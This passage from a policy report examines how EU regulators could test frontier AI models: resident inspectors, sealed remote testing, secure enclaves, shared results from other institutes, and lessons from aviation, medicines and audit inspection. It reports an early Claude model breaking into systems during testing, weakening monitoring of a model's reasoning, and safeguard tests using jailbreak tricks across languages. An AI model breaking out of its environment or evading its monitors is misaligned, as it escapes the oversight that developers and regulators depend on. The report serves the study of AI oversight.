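Hungary set out the idea in an informal discussion paper meant to start international talks on AI rules. Bede (2026), in a report for the Hungarian news site 444 based on agency copy, says the proposed body would be called the Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST). Its experts could join a developer's work before a model is released, assess risks and intervene if necessary, possibly by slowing or halting the model's development.

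Bede gives no legal basis or staff numbers for the plan, and does not say which records the experts would see or who they would report to. It is also unclear whether they would work in the developers' offices. Martino Lena describes the plan as putting EU safety teams "inside frontier labs", but experts could also follow a model's development from Brussels.

Existing law would support only part of this proposal. The Commission can already demand internal access to a model and appoint experts to use it, but only for one evaluation at a time. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, expressly empowers the Commission to enter the premises of the largest platforms. The AI Act gives it no such express power over model developers. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, but the AI Act does not clearly let it stop a company from training one. FAST would therefore need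 either a new EU law, which the Commission would normally have to propose, or the developers' consent.

Neither Bede nor Martino Lena reports a response to the paper from the Commission, another member state or a developer. Leaders of 21 countries and the Commission had already called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is close to Hungary's aim, but a government can support mandatory testing without wanting EU staff to be able to veto research.

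The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also said on 16 September that she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts "to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry-led standards developed alongside government oversight. They would probably be more willing to accept outside experts than to give outsiders the power to halt their work.

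Anthropic has accepted part of the idea. Martino Lena notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in a September essay. That commitment is voluntary, and the evaluators need not come from a government. Arriving at the EU telecoms ministers' meeting on 1 December, Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, pointed to similar proposals from Amodei but said that companies' voluntary promises were not enough. He wanted the EU to act together, seek an international agreement and move beyond studies and ministerial statements.

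Tanács spoke before the meeting, so his remarks show only what Hungary wanted from it. No decision by the ministers to create FAST is publicly known. They could not have created a team with binding powers that day because they had no draft law to vote on.

### Why deep access is hard to grant

The deepest access covers a model's internal state, its unfinished versions and the company's records, which developers guard most closely. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards, and a competitor who learned the training methods could save months of work.

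Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them, and because some questions, such as those that test detailed knowledge of biological weapons, are dangerous in themselves. A good arrangement has to protect both sides' secrets, and the three main options differ greatly in how well they do this.

### Working on the developer's premises

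A resident inspector would probably start as a new employee does, with a background check, a confidentiality agreement, a badge and a company computer. She would then use the company's own tools to test successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. She could read internal test results and ask the engineers about anything odd. Her findings would go to her own authority after being checked for trade secrets.

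Placing inspectors inside the laboratory keeps the weights in the building and lets inspectors find problems they did not know to look for. A remote evaluator can test only the model the developer has supplied, whereas an inspector on site might hear that an earlier checkpoint behaved strangely, or that a team dropped a test after a bad result. On-site inspectors are also well placed to examine the company's conduct, such as how much of its research it has handed over to its models.

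However, the developer can watch almost everything an inspector does. It owns the computer on which she types her questions, and its security staff have good reason to log her activity. She could keep her most sensitive questions off the company's systems, but then she could not put them to the model running there. The developer can also shape her work without lying, by inviting her to only some meetings or by being slow to prepare a checkpoint. An inspector who stays for a year is more likely to notice this than one who visits for a week.

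### Testing from Brussels in a sealed environment

The developer can instead set aside some of its own servers, load the model onto them and cut them off from the internet and the rest of the company. The evaluator connects from a secure room in Brussels and uploads a test program, which runs alongside the model and can record or alter the model's internal state. A filter lets out only what the two sides have agreed to release, such as scores and short extracts. When the evaluation ends, the developer wipes the servers. This is one way to provide the "de facto white-box" access described earlier.

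A limit on outgoing data makes stealing a model's weights much harder. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, smuggling them out would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years, even if nobody noticed. The limit protects smaller secrets less well, because a description of a new training method might fit on two pages.

A sealed environment keeps outsiders away from the test, but the developer runs the servers and could record the questions unless the Commission ordered it to switch off the logs. The Commission would find it hard to confirm from Brussels that the developer had complied.

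The developer could also load a slightly different model from the one it sells. The usual safeguard is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. Matching fingerprints would show that two files are identical, but only if the evaluator can trust the computer that calculated them. The evaluator could also ask the sealed model and the public one the same harmless questions and compare the answers, which would expose a crude substitution but probably not a careful one.

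Remote testing is otherwise the easiest of the three to start. It needs no visas or resident staff, and developers already use their own interfaces to give government testers model versions with fewer safeguards. Its main weakness compared with residence is that evaluators learn only about the model they are testing.

### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted in memory, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read them. An evaluation inside one works roughly as follows:

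1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and calculate the results. Both can inspect its code.
2. The chip loads the program and issues a signed statement of exactly what it has loaded. Each side checks the signature. This step is called attestation.
3. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends the questions the same way. Only the approved program receives the keys.
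4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and deletes the rest.

The questions stay hidden from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. The developer can still influence the test by supplying a specially prepared model, because attestation proves which program ran but not that the weights are the ones customers use. To check the weights, the evaluator would need the fingerprint of the public model, ideally also calculated in an enclave.

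UK AISI has tried the method with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for private data analysis. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the institute's work with OpenMined. The partners used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, rather than a frontier model, and ran it on a public set of biology questions. The pilot tested whether the two sides could complete an evaluation without showing each other their material, and they could.

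The test checked whether the system worked, so the model's score on the biology questions hardly mattered. The model and the questions were both public, so neither side had real secrets to protect and nobody had much reason to attack the system. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. A frontier model has to run across many chips at once, and all of those chips and the connections between them need protection.

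The larger difficulty is that a score alone is often not enough. In the *CyberDualEval* study, an evaluator who saw only the final count might have missed the 12 working attacks that ended in refusals. The agreed program could release full transcripts, but these might reveal the model's private reasoning, which the developer wants to hide. Hacking tests also need simulated networks with many machines, which are harder to put in an enclave than a list of questions.

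Enclaves can also fail. TEE.fail, an attack published by academic researchers in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD chips, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This matters a great deal if the developer owns the server. A data centre that neither side controls would reduce the risk, but the developer would have to send its encrypted weights there.

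### Who could still block each arrangement

Under US export rules, an EU official is normally a foreign person wherever she works, and so is the Commission. She does not need a licence for that reason alone, but may need one if she receives controlled technology or if the Commerce Department sends the developer another letter like the one of June 2026. The three arrangements differ in how much technology she receives.

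| Arrangement | Who could block it | How far the foreign-person rule matters |
|---|---|---|
| On the premises | The developer, or the US government through visas or an export letter | Most: she may read source code and training methods, which is the ordinary meaning of a release |
| Sealed remote testing | The developer, or the US government through an export letter | Less clear: it depends on whether remote use counts as an export, and recording the model's internal state strengthens the case that it does |
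| Both sides hidden | The developer, the owner of the data centre, or the US government through an export letter | Least: she receives only the agreed results, though a letter as broad as June's might still deter the developer |

The developer appears in every row because its engineers must prepare the model for each method. The Commission can fine a company that disobeys an access decision, but it cannot load the weights itself.

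European inspectors working inside a US laboratory might need the US government's consent as well as the developer's. A government generally cannot exercise official powers on another country's territory without that country's consent. An EU expert could visit a company in San Francisco as its guest, but if she ordered it to stop training a model, the US government could object that the EU was enforcing European law in California.

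### Objections to resident inspectors

The US government could also refuse visas to European inspectors with a say over frontier AI. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four other Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American social media platforms to censor.

The EU could avoid the visa problem by hiring Americans or by placing its team in a developer's European office. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin. A team there would be on EU territory, where the Commission's authority is much stronger, and could use the company's internal systems. But most of the people who train the models would be in California, so the inspectors would miss some of the informal knowledge that makes residence worthwhile. The export question would also remain.

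Europe can't avoid the access problem by inspecting its own companies. According to the European Commission, experts consulted by the AI Office said that frontier development is concentrated overseas and that other models are imperfect substitutes. A FAST team could get useful practice at a European developer, but it would learn little about the next model like Mythos.

Staffing is a more immediate obstacle. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If FAST placed four people with each of five developers, it would need 20, more than half of that unit, not counting cover for leave or staff for enforcement cases. Low pay and slow hiring have already held the AI Office back, and Transformer adds that it has been under pressure to hire staff from across the member states. A team of "EU experts" would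 probably face the same pressure.

In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm recommends that Germany copy UK AISI's freedom to pay above the usual government rates and to employ foreigners. The EU could write similar freedoms into the law that set up FAST. Good pay would let the EU compete for the few experienced evaluators who exist, though it would not quickly produce more of them.

Being based at a laboratory could also make inspectors too sympathetic to the company, a problem known as capture. They would eat with the engineers, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope for a much better-paid job at the same firm. Even honest inspectors could start giving the developer the benefit of the doubt. METR has acknowledged that its wish for good relations affected some of its judgements, although its staff were not based at the companies they reviewed.

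The EU could move inspectors between companies every year, have colleagues in Brussels review their findings, and bar them from joining a developer for some time after they leave. An inspector may need months to learn how a laboratory works, so yearly rotation would move her on just as she became useful. Review in Brussels seems the better protection because it keeps the experienced inspector in place but gives the final judgement to someone who does not work alongside the engineers.

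Inspectors with the power to halt development would also need a standard for when to use it. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and said it would not accept a further loss. A resident team might have learned of the problem weeks earlier, but the only available standard for how much loss of monitoring is too much was OpenAI's own. Martino Lena argues that extra experts do not solve this, because they still grade a model against criteria the developers set. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices and require them to explain each one. Without at least this shared list, FAST teams at two companies could see the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

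## Joint testing, shared results and outside auditors

The EU can also learn about a model from others who have access to it. The EU belongs to an international network of government institutes that test models together, and it could also ask American agencies for their results or read reports by auditors whom developers hire. These options would require fewer European staff than resident inspectors, but others would decide which models the EU learned about and how much it was told.

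### The network of government institutes

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The AI Office represents the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

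In their first joint exercise, specialists from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. They assessed its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent facts missing from the text it was given. They mainly wanted to find out whether different institutes get comparable results from the same test.

Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, which tested whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants translated harmful requests into ten languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, and put them to two open-weight models. The requests concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, and some used known tricks for getting round safeguards. Human reviewers and a language model judged the answers and did not always agree. The safeguards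 worked better in some languages than in others. Differences between languages matter to the EU, which has 24 official languages. The exercise covered only two of them, English and French.

A third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those on hacking. The participants used both open and closed models but took their tasks from published benchmarks. They said they were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores. The list of participants includes the European Commission but not the United States.

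Anyone could download the models in the first two exercises. For the closed models in the third, an ordinary commercial account would probably have been enough to run public benchmarks. No developer is publicly known to have given the whole network access to an unreleased model. The AI Office has gained practice and useful contacts from its membership, but it could not have learned from the exercises what Mythos Preview could do.

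The joint tests that did involve unreleased American models were smaller. In 2024 the US and British institutes, without the EU, examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published joint reports in November and December. Each institute ran its own tests of hacking, biology and software development, so the developers got two sets of findings.

The two institutes do not appear to have published a joint report on an American model since. They still work together, as their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows, and may have continued to test American models jointly without publishing the results.

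Adding the AI Office to such a test would be technically simple, since the institutes already know how to divide the work. The office could contribute tests in European languages, which the others are less likely to run. But CAISI and UK AISI receive closed models under their own agreements with developers, and probably could not pass a model to a third evaluator without the developer's consent. The developer would also have to worry about how the US government would react, as it would if the AI Office had requested the model separately.

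### What the signers of the Paris Call promised

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration.

The lists of signers differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and says others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI, without explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are on both lists.

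*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The European Commission is on neither list, so three EU governments signed a declaration on testing frontier models without the only EU body that can order such a test.

The developers promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives UK AISI early access and the AI Office none could therefore continue to do so without breaking its promise. The declaration does not define a qualified evaluator or specify who decides whether a test is appropriate.

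In a stronger passage, the signers commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, with independent evaluation throughout a model's life. But the AI Office is not a national authority in the usual sense, and an American developer could easily argue that the competent authority for its models is in Washington.

The promise about results may prove more useful to Europe. The signers agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. Britain's signature makes this promise somewhat more valuable because UK AISI has many results to contribute. But the limit to "non-sensitive" findings could exclude the results regulators most need, those on hacking and biological weapons, because a government or developer can most easily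 call these sensitive. CAISI is not bound by the agreement because the United States did not sign it.

Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments to share alerts better, but the declaration is more cautious. It describes the signers as committed to early warning systems, but on sharing news of serious hacking and loss-of-control incidents, they only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not specify how serious an incident has to be to be reported, how quickly a company must report it or which governments should hear about it. Developers with models on the EU market already have firmer reporting duties under the AI Act.

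The developers promised to have ways to shut down their models during training and internal use as well as after release, which probably goes further than the Act does. No outside body is to check this. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch one both list "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian copy omits the word. The declaration also sets no common limits on risk, as Stanciuc points out, so two signers could test the same model and disagree about whether it was safe to release.

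Two months earlier, on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen had told the European Parliament that countries should work together on testing and evaluating frontier models. The News International reported that she was expected to invite Canada and Britain to take part. Britain would be the more valuable partner because it has often received models before launch. But UK AISI depends on the developers' goodwill, so it would be unlikely to send Brussels detailed findings without asking them first. No testing agreement between the EU, Canada and Britain had become public by early December.

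### Whether American results could replace European ones

There is a reasonable case for relying on American tests. A model's hacking ability is the same in Europe as in the United States, so measuring it a second time may add little. CAISI has also tested versions with reduced safeguards, which the AI Office is not known to have received. The AI Office's small team could then spend its time on questions that nobody else is studying.

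Much depends on what those questions are. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of the most capable models to assess four specified risks and any others they identify. The table compares these four risks with what is publicly known about American testing.

| Risk in the EU's code | Do US agencies test for it? | Could Europe use the result? |
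|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes, through CAISI and under the June executive order | Mostly, if it knows the method and the version tested |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, with help from other agencies | Mostly, but much of the detail would probably stay secret |
| Loss of control over a model | Unclear; CAISI's published reports contain little on it | Only if the US agencies did such tests and shared them |
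| Harmful manipulation of people | No public sign of it | No, and tests would need to cover European languages |

The match is good for weapons and hacking but poor for the rest. CAISI tests whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent, which is a different problem from an agent escaping its developer's control by itself. American tests of safeguards might also mislead a European reader if the testers tested only in English, since the network's second exercise found differences between languages.

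The two governments also want the results for different purposes. NIST says that CAISI's agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The June order's aims, as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), include protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. These aims don't make a hacking score wrong, but the US agencies choose the tests and have no particular reason to choose ones that would help Brussels enforce the AI Act.

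European law also limits the use of foreign results. A CAISI test is not an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission could not order a developer to reduce a systemic risk based on it, though a bad result could give the Commission good reason to start its own evaluation. Tests of hacking ability also cannot show whether a developer has met its duties on documentation and copyright.

It is also unclear how much Washington would share. CAISI has published few of its results on American models, and the process set up by the June order is classified. Suppose the secret threshold for a dangerous model is 50 points and two models score 48 and 10. If the US government tells Brussels only that both are below the threshold, Brussels cannot tell that one is close enough that it may cross it after its next update. To use the result, the Commission would need the score, the threshold and some idea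 of how hard the tasks were.

The United States could still share classified results with the EU. A 2007 agreement between them sets out how to handle and protect each other's classified information, but it does not oblige either side to hand any over. Even if the Commission received a classified score, it might struggle to use it in a case, because a developer facing a fine is entitled to answer the evidence against it.

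Some Americans also want more openness. In a letter to President Trump on 9 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its co-signers wrote that the framework for reviewing models "must be public". Publishing the framework would let European officials judge what an American result meant, but they would still need the result itself.

For now, the Commission could reasonably rely on American tests of hacking and weapons knowledge instead of repeating them, if the US government shared the scores and methods for the version sold in Europe. Europe would still need its own tests of manipulation, loss of control and safeguards in languages other than English.

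### Auditors whom the developers hire

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

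Each company agreed to set up four layers of control. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the wording in some detail:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
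4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, since the accord as reported makes no other arrangement. The board committee reads the reports. The accord's stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but it does not require companies to share audits with them, with CAISI or with foreign regulators.

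The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies set some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

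Under the deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply. The company also sets those standards itself, so an auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" could approve a weak monitoring system that worked as designed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

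Still, an auditor with good access could examine things that a test of the finished model would miss, including training, internal use and the company's handling of incidents. American auditors would also not raise the visa or foreign-person problems that European inspectors do. Whether Europe gained anything would depend on what the auditors could publish or pass on.

### What METR found, and what readers could not see

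METR's reviews of Anthropic predate the December deadlines, but they show how a capable outside reviewer can disagree with a developer. METR's undated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* draws on non-public material to assess the company's February 2026 risk report. It concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, and Anthropic allowed that finding to be published.

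The October review concerned a different claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They trusted the company's safeguards and alignment training much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

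For a regulator, the reason the risk is low matters more than the conclusion that it is low. A conclusion based on good safeguards may also hold for the next model, but one based on the model's limited ability weakens with every more capable release, and Anthropic has released several models since July.

The public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that the reviewers could see in the internal one. Those examples made METR think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An official in Brussels who had read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable an impression of that monitoring.

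The review also covered Model 2, an internal Anthropic model that no regulator in Europe could have bought access to. It was the most capable model in the August report, slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. The AI Act may not apply to such a model while it stays inside the company, so a voluntary reviewer could assess the evidence about Model 2 even though the AI Office may have had no right to.

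For its October review, METR had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, so it could not check whether that report was complete. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. The reviewers had started before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and they expected later work to go deeper.

METR's next assessment went deeper, but the public saw less of the evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern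 because a detailed account of how a laboratory speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals. But according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who cannot see it have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Reviewers who get more access may generally have to accept tighter limits on what they publish. The October reviewers saw little beyond one report and published without redactions, while the November evaluators saw a great deal but could publish much less of it. Two cases are too few to prove a rule, but a developer will want more control over publication when the reviewer knows more of its secrets.

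An outside review can help even before the reviewer reaches a conclusion. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

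METR could at least tell readers when Anthropic had removed something and whether its own findings depended on the removed material. For the November assessment, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The Commission could use that table to identify evidence it needed to judge compliance, then request it under Article 91. The White House accord does not require the new auditors to publish anything similar. If they report only to the board, the Commission could still request their reports, but only if it knew the reports existed.

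## How aviation, medicines and auditing regulators inspect across borders

Regulators in other industries also have to oversee companies in countries where they have no authority. The EU accepts many of the US aviation regulator's findings about American aircraft, and the EU and US accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. American inspectors examine the Chinese firms that audit US-listed companies, but China let them in only after more than a decade of negotiation and an American threat to ban trading in those companies' shares.

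### Aircraft: Europe's reliance on American certificates

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's designs, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must also approve them before European airlines can fly them. Repeating all of the FAA's work would be slow and expensive. According to ISHN, a trade magazine on industrial safety, the second authority normally carries out a "validation", which checks the first authority's certification without fully duplicating it.

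The *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, in force since May 2011 and cited here from the FAA's working copy, requires each side to accept the other's findings that a design meets the applicable standards, as far as the annexes provide. This includes findings by manufacturers' own staff where the regulator has delegated the work to them. Each side must help the other gain "unimpeded access" to companies on its territory. Each may still take urgent safety measures alone, and if talks about a disputed finding fail, it can stop accepting such findings on 30 days' notice.

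The Boeing 737 MAX was the hardest test of this arrangement. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) gives most of the dates in the table.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June 2012 | Boeing applies to the FAA and EASA for approval |
| March 2017 | Both authorities approve the first version |
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people |
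| 12 March 2019 | EASA suspends flights in Europe, and the FAA follows a day later |
| 1 April 2019 | EASA tells the FAA what it intends to review itself |
| 20 November 2020 | The FAA publishes its final approval of the modified aircraft |
| 27 January 2021 | EASA lets the aircraft return to service |

EASA had approved the aircraft without properly examining MCAS, the software at the centre of both accidents. MCAS pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions, and it relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. According to EASA, nobody had adequately pointed MCAS out to the agency as new or critical, so its engineers concentrated on changes they knew about, such as the engines, spoilers and cockpit displays.

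EASA had an interest in explaining its mistake this way. But Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement as only a "major" failure, which allowed the company to analyse it less rigorously. An authority that saw only Boeing's classification would have had little reason to examine the system more closely.

EASA had also been growing less involved in FAA-approved projects for years. Its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement had led to this, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). In September 2017 the two authorities agreed to accept more of each other's approvals without doing their own technical review. They had approved the first 737 MAX six months earlier, so this change cannot explain why EASA missed MCAS.

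After the second crash, EASA spent more than 20 months on its own review. It examined the whole flight control system, flew its own tests and audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer. It found wiring that broke the rules on physical separation, so that one fault could have moved part of the tail without any command from the pilots. When EASA's pilots simulated several failures, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. However, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure, and the pandemic limited its time on Boeing's engineering simulator.

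According to Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*, Ky said EASA would from then on make its own assessments and become more involved in safety-critical systems, and he warned of delays. EASA now keeps a list of subjects that deserve particular attention when it validates large American aircraft. The December 2025 edition is 20 pages long (EASA, 2025), but EASA does not say in it that the accidents prompted the list.

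The two authorities can still reach their decisions at different times. The FAA certified a larger version, the 737 MAX 10, on 20 October 2026, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). Boeing was then still seeking European approval, which it hoped to get within "months", according to *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in “months”* (Ostrower). In 2021 EASA had got Boeing to agree to build a more reliable sensor system into this version from the start.

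A similar agreement on AI could oblige the US government to help European evaluators reach American developers, which it has no duty to do now. But the AI Office would need to be told about anything new in a model, in enough detail to decide which tests to run itself. If a model had a new way of delegating work to copies of itself and American testers considered it a minor feature, a European official who received only their final scores would not know to examine it.

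EASA could also insist on answers because European airlines could not fly the aircraft without its approval. The Commission does not approve AI models before they go on sale, and it can use interim measures to keep a model off the market only in urgent cases.

### Medicines: assessing the inspectors first

The EU and the US used to separately inspect medicine factories that supplied both markets, checking much the same things. They agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections but never fully put the agreement into practice, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). They amended it in 2017. This time, each side had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were as good as its own before relying on their inspections.

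The EU had to assess only the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in June 2017 it confirmed that the FDA had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect at a level equivalent to its own. The FDA had to assess the authorities of all 28 countries then in the EU. European regulators sent the FDA evidence of their capability, and FDA staff observed some of the audits in which EU countries check one another's inspectorates.

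Recognition first took effect on 1 November 2017, for the countries that the FDA had already approved, including France, Italy and Spain. Germany joined on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia, the last country, on 11 July. That was four days before a deadline after which the agreement allowed termination, according to RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*. The FDA's assessments took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. The FDA took longer to assess the authorities for veterinary medicines, finishing in May 2026.

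Under the agreement, EU importers no longer have to retest medicines made in the United States if the manufacturer has already carried out the required checks there. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on some FDA inspections in other countries. The agreement does not currently cover human vaccines.

Both sides "reserve the right to inspect in each other's territory at any time", although they expect to use it only in exceptional cases. An EU authority that receives a worrying report about an American factory can therefore send its own inspectors without ending the agreement.

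Before relying on CAISI's results, the EU could assess the centre in the same way, by reviewing its staff, methods and independence and watching its evaluators test a model. CAISI might do well on technical work but not on independence, since the White House removed one of its heads after four days. The Americans would have less to assess in Europe, because the Commission's evaluation capacity is not due until 2027.

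Assessing the inspectors works well for products that change often, because the FDA does not have to reassess Germany's inspectors whenever a German factory makes a new tablet. But the FDA has legal powers to inspect factories, whereas CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. If a developer refused, there would be no American result for Europe to recognise.

European law would also need to change. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act allows foreign testing bodies to assess high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but it has no equivalent arrangement for general-purpose models.

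### Auditing: access under threat of delisting

Investors rely on auditors to check companies' accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those auditors, including foreign firms that audit US-listed companies. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but Chinese authorities had always obstructed its inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 audit firms there signed reports for 191 public companies together worth about $1.9 trillion, according to the PCAOB.

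Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. According to PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), under the act the board determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If it found this three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would have to ban trading in the shares of companies that used those firms. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

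The PCAOB made its first findings against China in 2021. On 26 August 2022 it signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry that met three conditions:

- The board alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors would see complete audit papers and could keep the information they needed.
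- They could interview and take testimony from everyone involved in an audit.

The board then checked whether China would keep its word. Over nine weeks from September to November, more than 30 staff in Hong Kong inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. They deliberately included some types of audit that China had previously treated as sensitive, such as those of large state-owned companies. Chinese authorities supplied everything the inspectors asked for, and on 15 December the board withdrew its 2021 findings.

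The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, all four at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC. In each, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the company's accounts or financial controls, though the accounts could still have been correct. Investors had therefore been relying on weak audits without knowing it. The PCAOB said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results, so Chinese auditors may not have been unusually bad.

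The PCAOB has continued to use its access. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, and the firm and its only partner agreed to a $75,000 fine, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

American officials are still not sure that China is keeping to the agreement. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming it (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China and watched inspections in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls this the first such visit by a PCAOB chairman since the agreement took effect.

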